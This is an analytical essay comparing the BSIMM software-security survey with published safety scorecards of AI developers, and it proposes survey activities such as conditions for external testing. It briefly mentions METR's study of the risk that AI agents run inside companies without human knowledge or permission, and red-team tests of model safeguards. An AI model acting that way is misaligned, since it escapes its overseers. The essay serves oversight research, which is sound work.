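SAFECode, a non-profit body whose members were eight large software vendors, published a guide to interpreting BSIMM in November 2011. Six of the eight had taken part in the survey and held six of its ten highest scores, so the guide's criticism came mostly from firms that had done well. SAFECode called BSIMM perhaps the only source of real-world, quantitative data on security programmes across many organisations. But it objected that a snapshot of current practice will miss practices that are just emerging, and that a firm that adopted only the most common activities would not deal with poor secure coding, which SAFECode considered the root cause of the problem.

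In *BSIMM versus SAFECode and Other Kaiju Cinema*, McGraw and Migues answered the first objection by saying that BSIMM kept growing, that they updated the model to fit the data, and that they had begun to measure some firms a second time. Updates shorten the delay but don't remove it. For example, BSIMM's ninth edition, in 2018, announced that three new activities clearly showed cloud security to be "becoming mainstream". All three entered the list with a count of zero, so the survey could not yet show how far the practices had spread.

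The later data give SAFECode's second objection some support. In the assessments since 2015 that Weir and colleagues analysed, 89% of firms secured their machines and networks, but 7% used secure coding standards and 1% enforced them. However, 72% used automated tools alongside manual code review, which can catch coding errors after developers make them.

Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022) described a significant spike in the use and enforcement of coding standards after several years of decline, presumably because automated tests had made the standards much easier to enforce. If so, they were just as valuable when hardly anyone used them, but harder to enforce.

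McGraw and Migues mainly answered that secure software needs policies, supplier contracts, monitoring and so on as well as good engineers, and that SAFECode was generalising from eight firms that all sold software. This is a fair defence of a broad survey. But they also said that when the security leaders of several firms carry out an activity, "there is some logical reason for them to do so". Wall (2012), in *informIT*, thought this too kind. In Wall's experience, firms also do things because of office politics, to protect themselves from blame, or because they believe security myths. Many firms can share these reasons, so finding the same activity at forty companies does not rule them out.

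In their reply, McGraw and Migues also acknowledged that BSIMM measures the breadth of a firm's security work much more than its depth, so a start-up with one application could get the same score as a vendor with thousands of developers and a budget in the millions. They did not think this mattered much to customers, most of whom only wanted to separate vendors that "have a clue" from those that do not. For that purpose, they thought a BSIMM score gave more than enough information to support a buying decision. That is a strong claim for a model its makers call purely descriptive, because a buyer who relies on the score assumes that more activities mean safer software.

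### Large firms' habits and small firms' needs

*BSIMM meets Joe the Programmer*, published by the security research firm Securosis in January 2011, asked whether BSIMM was any use to ordinary programmers. The analyst who wrote it said the firms in the survey had resources "far in excess of anything I have ever seen". Small teams, the analyst wrote, wanted to know which two techniques they needed most out of design review, code review, penetration testing and a couple of others. They did not want to hear about thirty activities, let alone sixty.

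A defender of BSIMM replied in the comments by comparing it to Pantone, the standard set of reference colours. One can hold the colours up to a painting and note which ones the artist used, without telling anybody to paint with them. This answers the complaint that BSIMM would overwhelm a small team, since nobody has to do everything on the list. The commenter added that others might learn from these artists if they "are doing good art using these colors", but BSIMM does not measure whether the surveyed companies' software is secure.

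A criticism that is harder to answer came in another comment on Securosis's post, from the development manager of a small company that took security seriously. The manager had started a BSIMM analysis and abandoned it because too many of the questions had no meaningful answer. The company had no security programme; security was part of how its people built and ran their systems. BSIMM falls short even as a description of such a firm, because the survey has no way to record security work done in this form.

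Firms with more staff tended to do more central security activities. In the companion article, Weir and colleagues compared the number of these activities at each firm with its number of security specialists, including those embedded in development teams. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect relationship. They used the logarithm of staff numbers so that each doubling counts equally. This correlation accounts for about 48% of the variation between firms, not the 69% stated in the article. The correlation with the number of developers was lower, at 0.49.

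A small firm can match a very large one's score, as McGraw and Migues said, but it usually will not, because the total score largely reflects how many people a company has assigned to security. A firm with three specialists should bear this in mind before worrying about a below-average score.

### When the firms in the pool change

BSIMM's owners announce each edition with a list of practices that have grown or declined. Part of any such change comes from firms joining and leaving the data pool. Suppose that 20 firms left and 10 joined between the fifteenth edition, which had 121 firms, and the sixteenth, which had 111. Practices could then appear to grow or decline even if none of the firms that stayed changed anything.

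| | Firms | Firms doing the activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteenth edition | 121 | 60 | 50% |
| Firms that left | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Firms that joined | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Sixteenth edition | 111 | 63 | 57% |

The share of firms doing the activity has grown by 14%, from 49.6% to 56.8%, although no company has started or stopped doing it. Even if the number of firms doing it had stayed at 60, the share would have grown by 9% because the pool is smaller.

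The headline findings in BSIMM16 include a 10% rise in teams using attack intelligence to track AI vulnerabilities, a 12% rise in ranking risks to decide where AI-generated code is safe to deploy, and a 10% rise in adding custom rules to code-scanning tools to catch flaws in such code (Black Duck, 2026). Black Duck concluded that AI was reshaping security priorities more than any other force. The announcement does not give the number of firms that joined or left, or make clear whether the percentages refer to counts or shares. Firms joining or leaving could account for changes this small.

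The counts behind the AI findings can also show only that more firms do certain things, not that they do them because of AI. BSIMM's list already included gathering attack intelligence, ranking applications by risk and tailoring the rules of automated tools in 2020, before AI-generated code was a common concern, and BSIMM16 left the framework's structure unchanged. The claim that AI is the reason presumably comes from what people told the assessors, which may well be correct but is a different kind of evidence.

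Larger percentage increases are not always more reliable. In 2022, Synopsys reported a 175% increase in firms that, after finding a serious bug in live software, track down and fix every other instance of it. Only 3% of firms did this in the assessments from 2015 to 2020. When an activity is that rare, going from 4 firms to 11 is enough to produce a 175% increase, and a few new participants could account for most of it.

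The thirteenth and fourteenth editions each covered 130 firms, according to Synopsys' *An analysis of the top software security initiatives* (2023), but some firms may have left between editions and been replaced by others.

The mix of firms has probably been changing as well. The 130 firms in the 2022 edition had about 410,000 developers, an average of about 3,150 each. The 111 in BSIMM16 have 223,700, or about 2,000 each. A few very large companies leaving could explain the whole drop. Since bigger firms tend to do more activities, this shift could hide progress at the firms that stayed.

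BSIMM's comparisons of firms with their own earlier scorecards avoid this problem. The 2022 edition compares firms' first assessments with their second and with their third. The results apply only to firms that chose to pay for another assessment, which may be the ones that had improvements to show. These comparisons are still better evidence than the headline percentages for judging whether a practice is spreading.

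## What existing scorecards of AI developers measure

Several groups publish safety scores for named AI developers, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whereas BSIMM does not let outsiders see how a particular bank scored. The groups work mostly from what the companies have made public. Their scorecards have similar titles but rate different things.

A company can promise in its safety framework to have outsiders test a model before release, publish a description of such tests, or have them carried out without telling anyone. In any of these cases, the released model may behave well or badly. If two scorecards measure different parts of this, a company can do well on one and badly on the other without either scorecard being wrong.

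### Promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates what developers promise to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so outsiders can check their judgement.

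The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet in SaferAI's format. Governance makes up 25% of the total score, decision-making makes up 25% of the governance score, and four equally weighted criteria make up the decision-making score. Anthropic scored 25% for naming an owner for every key risk, 0% for a management risk committee that meets regularly, 75% for rules on go/no-go decisions and 75% for escalation procedures, an average of 44%. Each criterion is worth 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the total, so a company that added a risk committee to its framework could gain at most 1.6 points out of 100.

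Overall scores in the twelve-framework study ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they took their criteria from industries with decades of practice.

Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%. A company that matched the strongest existing promise on every criterion would therefore score three times the median. This is close to BSIMM's approach because every promise in the ceiling comes from a real company, like the activities on BSIMM's first list. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance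 practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

SaferAI's July 2025 ratings were based on companies' frameworks, not their actual practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) was therefore too generous in describing a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented a measure in exemplary fashion. A company can raise or lower its score by editing a document. Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

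A developer can also make a precise commitment without a clear way to enforce it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance (the most risk it is prepared to accept), while Anthropic scored 7%. A year later, reviewers for the same institute found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority for its framework, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

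SaferAI also keeps public ratings on its website and had updated them by July 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes only what the policies have in common and does not score them.

Policy scoring goes back at least to 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gave Meta's policies 48%. Meta did well on research into AI risks but lost points on preventing misuse and on securing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The centre connected these losses to the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same debate has continued around scorecards since then.

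### Disclosures

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition, rates how much companies reveal. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer states the size of its model or how it acquired its training data. A company earns the point by giving the information, even if it describes a poor practice. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

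The average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024, partly because the team replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. Changes to BSIMM's list of activities also make its trends harder to interpret.

The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. The team asks companies to prepare reports on themselves, and the share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, which implies that the team approached about 23. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the seven as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. For the other six companies it assessed, including Anthropic and Mistral, the team compiled reports from public information and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. A company that writes its own report can disclose new information,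 so its score partly reflects whether it was willing to take part.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects and publishes disclosures without scoring them. Its reporting scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* contains structured questions for organisations about the code's 11 actions, covering matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD lists participating organisations but, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes, does not endorse or certify them.

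The scheme opened in February 2025. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed submissions from 20 organisations, although the OECD's website now puts the first round at 25 reports. Participants included telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD analysis found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole.

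These reports are hard to turn into counts. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, found that most of them described risk management in general terms with few numbers, and that they were sometimes difficult to compare because organisations could tailor their answers. One organisation may leave out a practice that another describes in detail, because the question did not require a yes or no answer.

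On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a second version aimed at smaller firms, which more than 50 companies had pledged to complete (OECD, 2026). This will bring in more organisations, but most will not be frontier developers.

### Practices, judged from outside

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, tried to rate what AI companies do. For the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and used public information to give seven companies percentage scores. Stein-Perlman grouped the actions into categories and weighted both the actions and the categories by importance, so the scores depend on one person's view of what matters most.

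In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman reported not feeling "great about the numbers" on AI Lab Watch and seeing the site mostly as a collection of information, but still considered the numbers better than any substitute. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, which is a good question about any weighted score. A company that scores 37% on AI Lab Watch has to work back through two sets of weights to find out what it did, whereas a BSIMM firm that does 37 activities can list them directly. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

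The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute chose the companies based on a leaderboard of AI models, their continued investment in new models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
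|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
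| **Overall grade (score)** | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |

The risk assessment domain covers practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and paying outsiders who find flaws. The safety frameworks domain covers companies' promises, rated using SaferAI's indicators. Current harms includes how models behave on four sets of safety tests and companies' records on privacy, serious incidents and military work. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and research towards that end. Governance covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.

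The information sharing domain covers political activity as well as disclosures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Fortune (2025) reported that the Institute itself had recruited signatories for a statement of this kind. The standard for an A in this domain includes campaigning for stronger safety rules. A company's lobbying is not evidence of how carefully it handles its own models, though it may well matter to the public.

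The Institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and gave them to seven outside reviewers, who each graded companies only in domains that matched their expertise. The staff converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. For example, OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

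Because the domains count equally, an indicator's influence depends on how many others share its domain. If a reviewer weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four on existential safety would be worth 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would be worth 1/60. But the Institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise what they thought most important.

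This freedom led to uneven treatment. The Institute added military use as an indicator in this edition and collected evidence on it for every company. It reports that xAI and Mistral seek defence work and that four other companies have dropped earlier bans on it, yet the reviewers explicitly counted military use against only Anthropic. Reviewers also handled missing evidence differently. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little on governance to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

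The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far its reviewers agreed.

The Institute acknowledges the main weakness in its evidence, which is that companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to tell whether a company does little or just doesn't report what it does. The Institute cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Although protecting model weights is an important practice, the Institute left out how much companies spend on it because they rarely disclose the amount.

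Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers include eminent researchers, and people who worry about a danger may be best at spotting weak defences against it. But a panel with different concerns could have graded the same evidence differently, which is a greater problem for letter grades than for a list of facts.

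Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence when they share sources. The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one domain and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for another, and it gives developers credit for taking part in Hiroshima reporting. SaferAI and the Institute both ranked Anthropic first, but they relied partly on the same material.

### The companies' own answers

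On 20 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed the nine companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that did not. Companies that do more for safety may be more willing to describe it. But answering may also have raised their scores, because it gives the reviewers extra evidence and the index counts participation as one of its indicators. The final ranking does not show how much each of these explanations contributed.

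Five of the nine companies responded, but at most three gave new answers about whistleblowing, the subject of 16 of the 34 questions on the form printed in the index. Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered the first of these 16 by saying that nothing had changed since the previous year, and skipped the other 15.

Outside the whistleblowing section, three questions drew a reply from all five.

| Question, in brief | OpenAI | Z.ai | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
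|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did independent organisations test your most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did you release the same version that went through the final safety evaluations? | Unclear (see below) | Yes | Yes | No, but we described the changes | Yes |
| How far have you implemented your safety framework? | In progress | No framework published | Substantially | Fully | Substantially |

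The replies on outside testing show why a survey needs to define what counts as a "yes". The Institute defined independent organisations as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. Google DeepMind answered yes but said it pays its testers, with measures to keep the payment from depending on their conclusions. OpenAI named several testers but described only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it. METR had chosen not to evaluate the model in question directly. On a strict reading of the definition, OpenAI therefore had two qualifying testers, both government bodies, and Google DeepMind may have had none.

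Paying testers is reasonable, but an assessor would have to decide whether paid testers count before scoring any developer, just as BSIMM's rules specify that automatic waivers do not count as enforcing a gate.

On the second question, Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had described every later change in the model's documentation. It commented that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention some very minor changes, and pointed instead to a fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship for these purposes. OpenAI's published reply is identical to Google DeepMind's, including the references to Google's models. This is presumably a copying error, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown.

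For the third question, companies rated how fully they had implemented their own frameworks. Google DeepMind claimed the most complete implementation, but the reviewers ranked its framework below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These results are compatible because one company can fully implement a modest framework while another is still implementing an ambitious one. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". Companies that chose this option were asked to list what was still missing, but neither published reply lists anything.

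The Institute told companies in advance that it would publish their answers in full, and asked them not to include confidential information. Publishing the answers lets readers inspect the evidence, which BSIMM's readers cannot do. But a company has less reason to admit a gap in public than in a private assessment.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that more than half now took part after an early lack of interest. xAI, which had answered before, did not do so this time.

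### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. It argued that customers who download its models can add safety controls that suit them, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reported that Mistral also told AFP that the index's framework did not fit how it develops models.

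The objection has some merit. One indicator rates whether a developer stops people from fine-tuning a model (training it further) to remove its safeguards. A developer can restrict fine-tuning on its own servers but has little control once people have downloaded the model. Outsiders can also study an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but the index's indicator for outside testing covers only tests before release. No indicator credits a developer for safety controls that its customers add.

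These points cannot explain most of Mistral's result. The fine-tuning indicator belongs to the current harms domain, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. If the reviewers had given Mistral a B- in that domain, the highest grade any company received there, its overall score would have risen by less than 0.5, from 0.33 to below 0.83, because a B- covers scores below 3.0. Mistral would have overtaken DeepSeek and xAI but still trailed Alibaba Cloud, which also releases open-weight models.

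Mistral also scored lower because it had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, neither of which depends on how a company releases its models. A company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy and test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain, so openness does not lower a company's score on every scorecard. Mistral did badly on this index too. Its score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, and it earned nothing for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it does not communicate about its training datasets. Mistral told Axios that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on concentrated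 power, but withholding this information makes its own models harder to scrutinize.

### How close anyone has come to a BSIMM for AI

All these scorecards start from a view of what companies ought to do or disclose, so they are prescriptive. Some of their contents are descriptive all the same. Behind the letter grades, the Future of Life Institute collected facts that anyone could count in BSIMM's way:

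- Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework.
- Two had published a whistleblowing policy.
- Two had published a specification of how their models should behave.
- None had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people to cause harm, for the flagship model in the index.

A safety manager could use these counts without accepting the Institute's views on superintelligence. The last count also shows an advantage of starting with what experts want, since a list built only from what these nine companies did for these models would have left out uplift trials.

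The counts are still less informative than BSIMM's because they mainly cover what a company has published, and "published a safety framework" is a much looser test than BSIMM's conditions for a gate. The transparency index marks its indicators more consistently, but it awards points for disclosure. The Hiroshima reports describe practices in the companies' own words, and nobody marks each practice as present or absent.

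In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, used a method closer to BSIMM's. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could reveal, and published a combined report that did not need the companies' approval. The private reports resemble BSIMM's confidential scorecards, and METR, like BSIMM, tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

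The terms were generous to the companies. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer joined and then withdrew. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

However, METR examined only the danger that AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It did not check the companies against a common list of safety practices or count how many followed each one. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

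BSIMM draws its list from observed practice, has assessors interview staff and apply the same conditions to every company, and publishes counts instead of individual scores. No published survey of AI developers appears to have combined these main parts of its method. METR's pilot does show, though, that four of the leading developers will give an outsider confidential information on agreed terms. The table compares the existing scorecards with BSIMM.

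| Scorecard | What it rates | Evidence | Who judges | Scoring | Descriptive in BSIMM's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Practices, promises, disclosures, model behaviour and political positions | Public documents, test results and a company survey | Seven outside reviewers | Letter grades, with no fixed weights within domains | Only some of the underlying facts |
| SaferAI's framework study | Promises | Published safety frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | 65 weighted criteria, from 0 to 100% | Only the peer ceiling |
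| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosures | Companies' reports, or public information where a company files none | University researchers | 100 indicators, one point each | In its marking, but not in its choice of indicators |
| AI Lab Watch (not maintained since September 2025) | Practices and plans | Public information | One researcher | Weighted percentages | Only the information it collected |
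| Hiroshima reporting | Companies' accounts of their practices | Companies' published answers | Nobody | None | Partly: it records practices but does not count them |
| BSIMM, for comparison | Practices | Interviews and other evidence gathered inside the firm | Assessors working for BSIMM's owner | Each activity present or absent | Yes |

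## Listing the activities and choosing whom to assess

BSIMM's activities are about flaws in software, so a survey of AI developers needs its own list. The surveyors would have to draft headings, interview a first group of companies, write down what those companies do, merge duplicates, and check that two assessors would judge the same evidence the same way.

### Candidates from written policies

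Developers' own safety frameworks are an obvious source of interview topics. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks and counts how many contain each of nine elements. The right-hand column of the table suggests an activity that an assessor could look for under each element.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 | A candidate activity |
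|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | A named executive signs a dated decision on whether each new model has reached a threshold |
| Security of model weights | 11 | People from outside the security team try to steal the weights at least once a year |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Testers try to get past the safeguards before each release |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | No release goes ahead without written confirmation that the model meets the conditions |
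| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Named staff can stop a training run and have practised doing so |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Testers give the model extra training or tools before judging what it can do |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Staff repeat dangerous-capability tests at set points during training |
| Accountability | 12 | Someone outside the safety team checks each year whether staff followed the policy |
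| Updating the policy | 12 | The company publishes every change to the policy and the reason for it |

METR counted what the policies say. All twelve include accountability, for example, which METR defines as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms". The candidate activities are instead things that staff either did or did not do. They are only prompts for the interviews, because BSIMM's rule of observation would allow an activity onto the list only after an assessor had found it at a company.

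A list drawn only from these policies would also leave out any activities they don't cover. For instance, none of METR's nine elements is specifically about workplace culture or communication with the public.

### What experts wanted in 2023

Another possible source is a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and received 51 responses.

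On average, 85% of the experts agreed with each statement, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Seven practices, including dangerous-capability tests and outside audits of models, had 98% support. On a scale from -2 to 2, average ratings ranged from 1.9 for assessing risks before release to 0.4 for notifying other developers.

This survey was prescriptive, so its results don't show what companies actually do. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more strongly (1.54 on average) than academics did (1.16), but a researcher can believe that developers should commission outside audits while working for one that does not. The median respondent finished the questionnaire in 11 minutes, and agreeing with a practice is much easier than carrying it out.

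The percentages are also too old to be quoted as what experts think today. Schuett and colleagues collected the answers in April and May 2023, a few months before any developer published a safety framework. They included outside model audits in their list based on what developers planned to do rather than what they were already doing.

The statements could still provide a reasonable first set of practice areas: development, deployment, monitoring, risk management, external scrutiny, information security, communication and culture. A ninth area could cover the use of new models inside the company before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes alignment tests that can block internal use and an initial period in which only some staff can use the model.

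### Interviews and duplicates

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a first group of about five companies is realistic. An interviewer could ask staff to go through their last major release from the end of training to launch, explaining who tested what, who saw the results and who could have stopped the release. For each practice, the interviewer should record who does what and when, because an assessor can't mark a statement as vague as "we take security very seriously" and needs one like "two people must approve every copy of the weights".

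Companies use different names for similar practices. Anthropic's framework has "Capability Thresholds", OpenAI's has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind's has "Critical Capability Levels". All three mark a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protections, so the survey should list them as one activity. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more than most companies on numerical test scores. The survey should list setting a threshold as a score on a named test separately, because a company can have thresholds without defining them that way.

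A good rule is to merge two items if the same evidence would always settle both, and to keep them separate if a company could do one without the other. Too much merging hides differences between companies, and too little gives extra weight to whatever the authors happened to describe in most detail.

### Would two assessors agree?

Before the list is used, two assessors who did not write it should separately mark each activity as "present" or "absent", based on the same interview notes and documents. Suppose they assess 20 activities at five companies, which makes 100 decisions each. Both mark "present" in 50 cases and "absent" in 30. Only the first assessor marks "present" in 12 cases, and only the second does in the other 8.

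They agree in 80% of cases, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. The first assessor marked "present" 62% of the time and the second 58%, so two people marking at random at those rates would agree in 0.62 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.42 = 52% of cases. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

This is close to the 0.51 that Weir and colleagues' team got before agreeing on rules.

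Kappa can mislead when nearly every company does nearly everything on the list. If the assessors both marked "present" in 90 of 100 cases and disagreed on the other ten, with each marking "present" in five, they would agree 90% of the time. Kappa would still be slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. With so few companies, reading the disagreements one by one is more useful, since each probably points to a condition that the description left out.

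### "Does external testing", taken apart

"Does external testing" would be a poor activity to list because developers with very different arrangements would get the same mark. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures about outside tests of their main models. OpenAI listed nine testing organisations for GPT-5 and said the longest continuous access was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind gave its testers three to five weeks and paid them, but did not name them. xAI did not name its testers either, and reported giving them more than five weeks. Z.ai named a Chinese ministry's academy. xAI and Z.ai said their tests were complete before staff used the models widely, while OpenAI's finished afterwards.

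The vague item can be split into four activities, covering access, timing, independence and power to delay a release. The table marks these for one OpenAI release and one Anthropic release. The evidence for OpenAI is mainly *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a summary by SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology. The evidence for Anthropic is mainly *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in which METR examined how well the model could do AI research.

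| Activity | Present only if | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders an unguarded version | An outside organisation tests for a severe risk with the safeguards against that risk switched off | Present | Unsettled |
| Get outside findings on the final version | The organisation reports, before release, on the same version that the company releases | Probably present | Unsettled |
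| Let outsiders publish freely | The organisation can publish its pre-release findings without the company's approval | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Let outsiders delay a release | A written agreement gives the organisation the right to hold up a release | No sign of it | No sign of it |

OpenAI clearly meets the condition on access. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with neither trained-in biological safeguards nor separate filters. METR had access to Mythos 5.2 through an API. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. METR may therefore have had a less guarded version than the public gets. But those safeguards have little to do with a test of AI research, so the description would need to specify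 what an assessor should do when there is no relevant safeguard to switch off.

The dates settle most of the timing question for OpenAI. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. With the separate filters off, the first version had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. In response to the early report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

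An assessor would still have to confirm that OpenAI released the last version SecureBio tested. This is a concern because Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November, and a later METR assessment calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR's findings may therefore describe a different version from the one released.

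Whether a tester meets the condition on publishing depends on what happens when the tester and the company disagree. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, and METR signed off on the result, so it is unclear who would have prevailed in a dispute. SecureBio chose its own methods and published an unflattering finding, but this doesn't prove it could publish without approval, since a company can approve an unflattering report. The terms can also vary between releases and testers. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol, so that work would not have met the condition.

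Payment also affects independence, but the survey should list it as a separate activity, because a "no" to a combined item would not show which condition the company had failed. The wording should also make clear whether access and tokens (units of model use) count as payment. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, but it acknowledges that the companies it has worked with have provided both, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

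SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to change its model, but this influence did not amount to a right to delay the release. OpenAI's alignment tests can block internal use, but the company itself holds that power. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute had tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, so the institute evidently could not delay that launch. Governments can intervene by law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which had been released days earlier. The condition excludes such interventions by requiring a written agreement, because a company does not deserve credit for being subject to the law.

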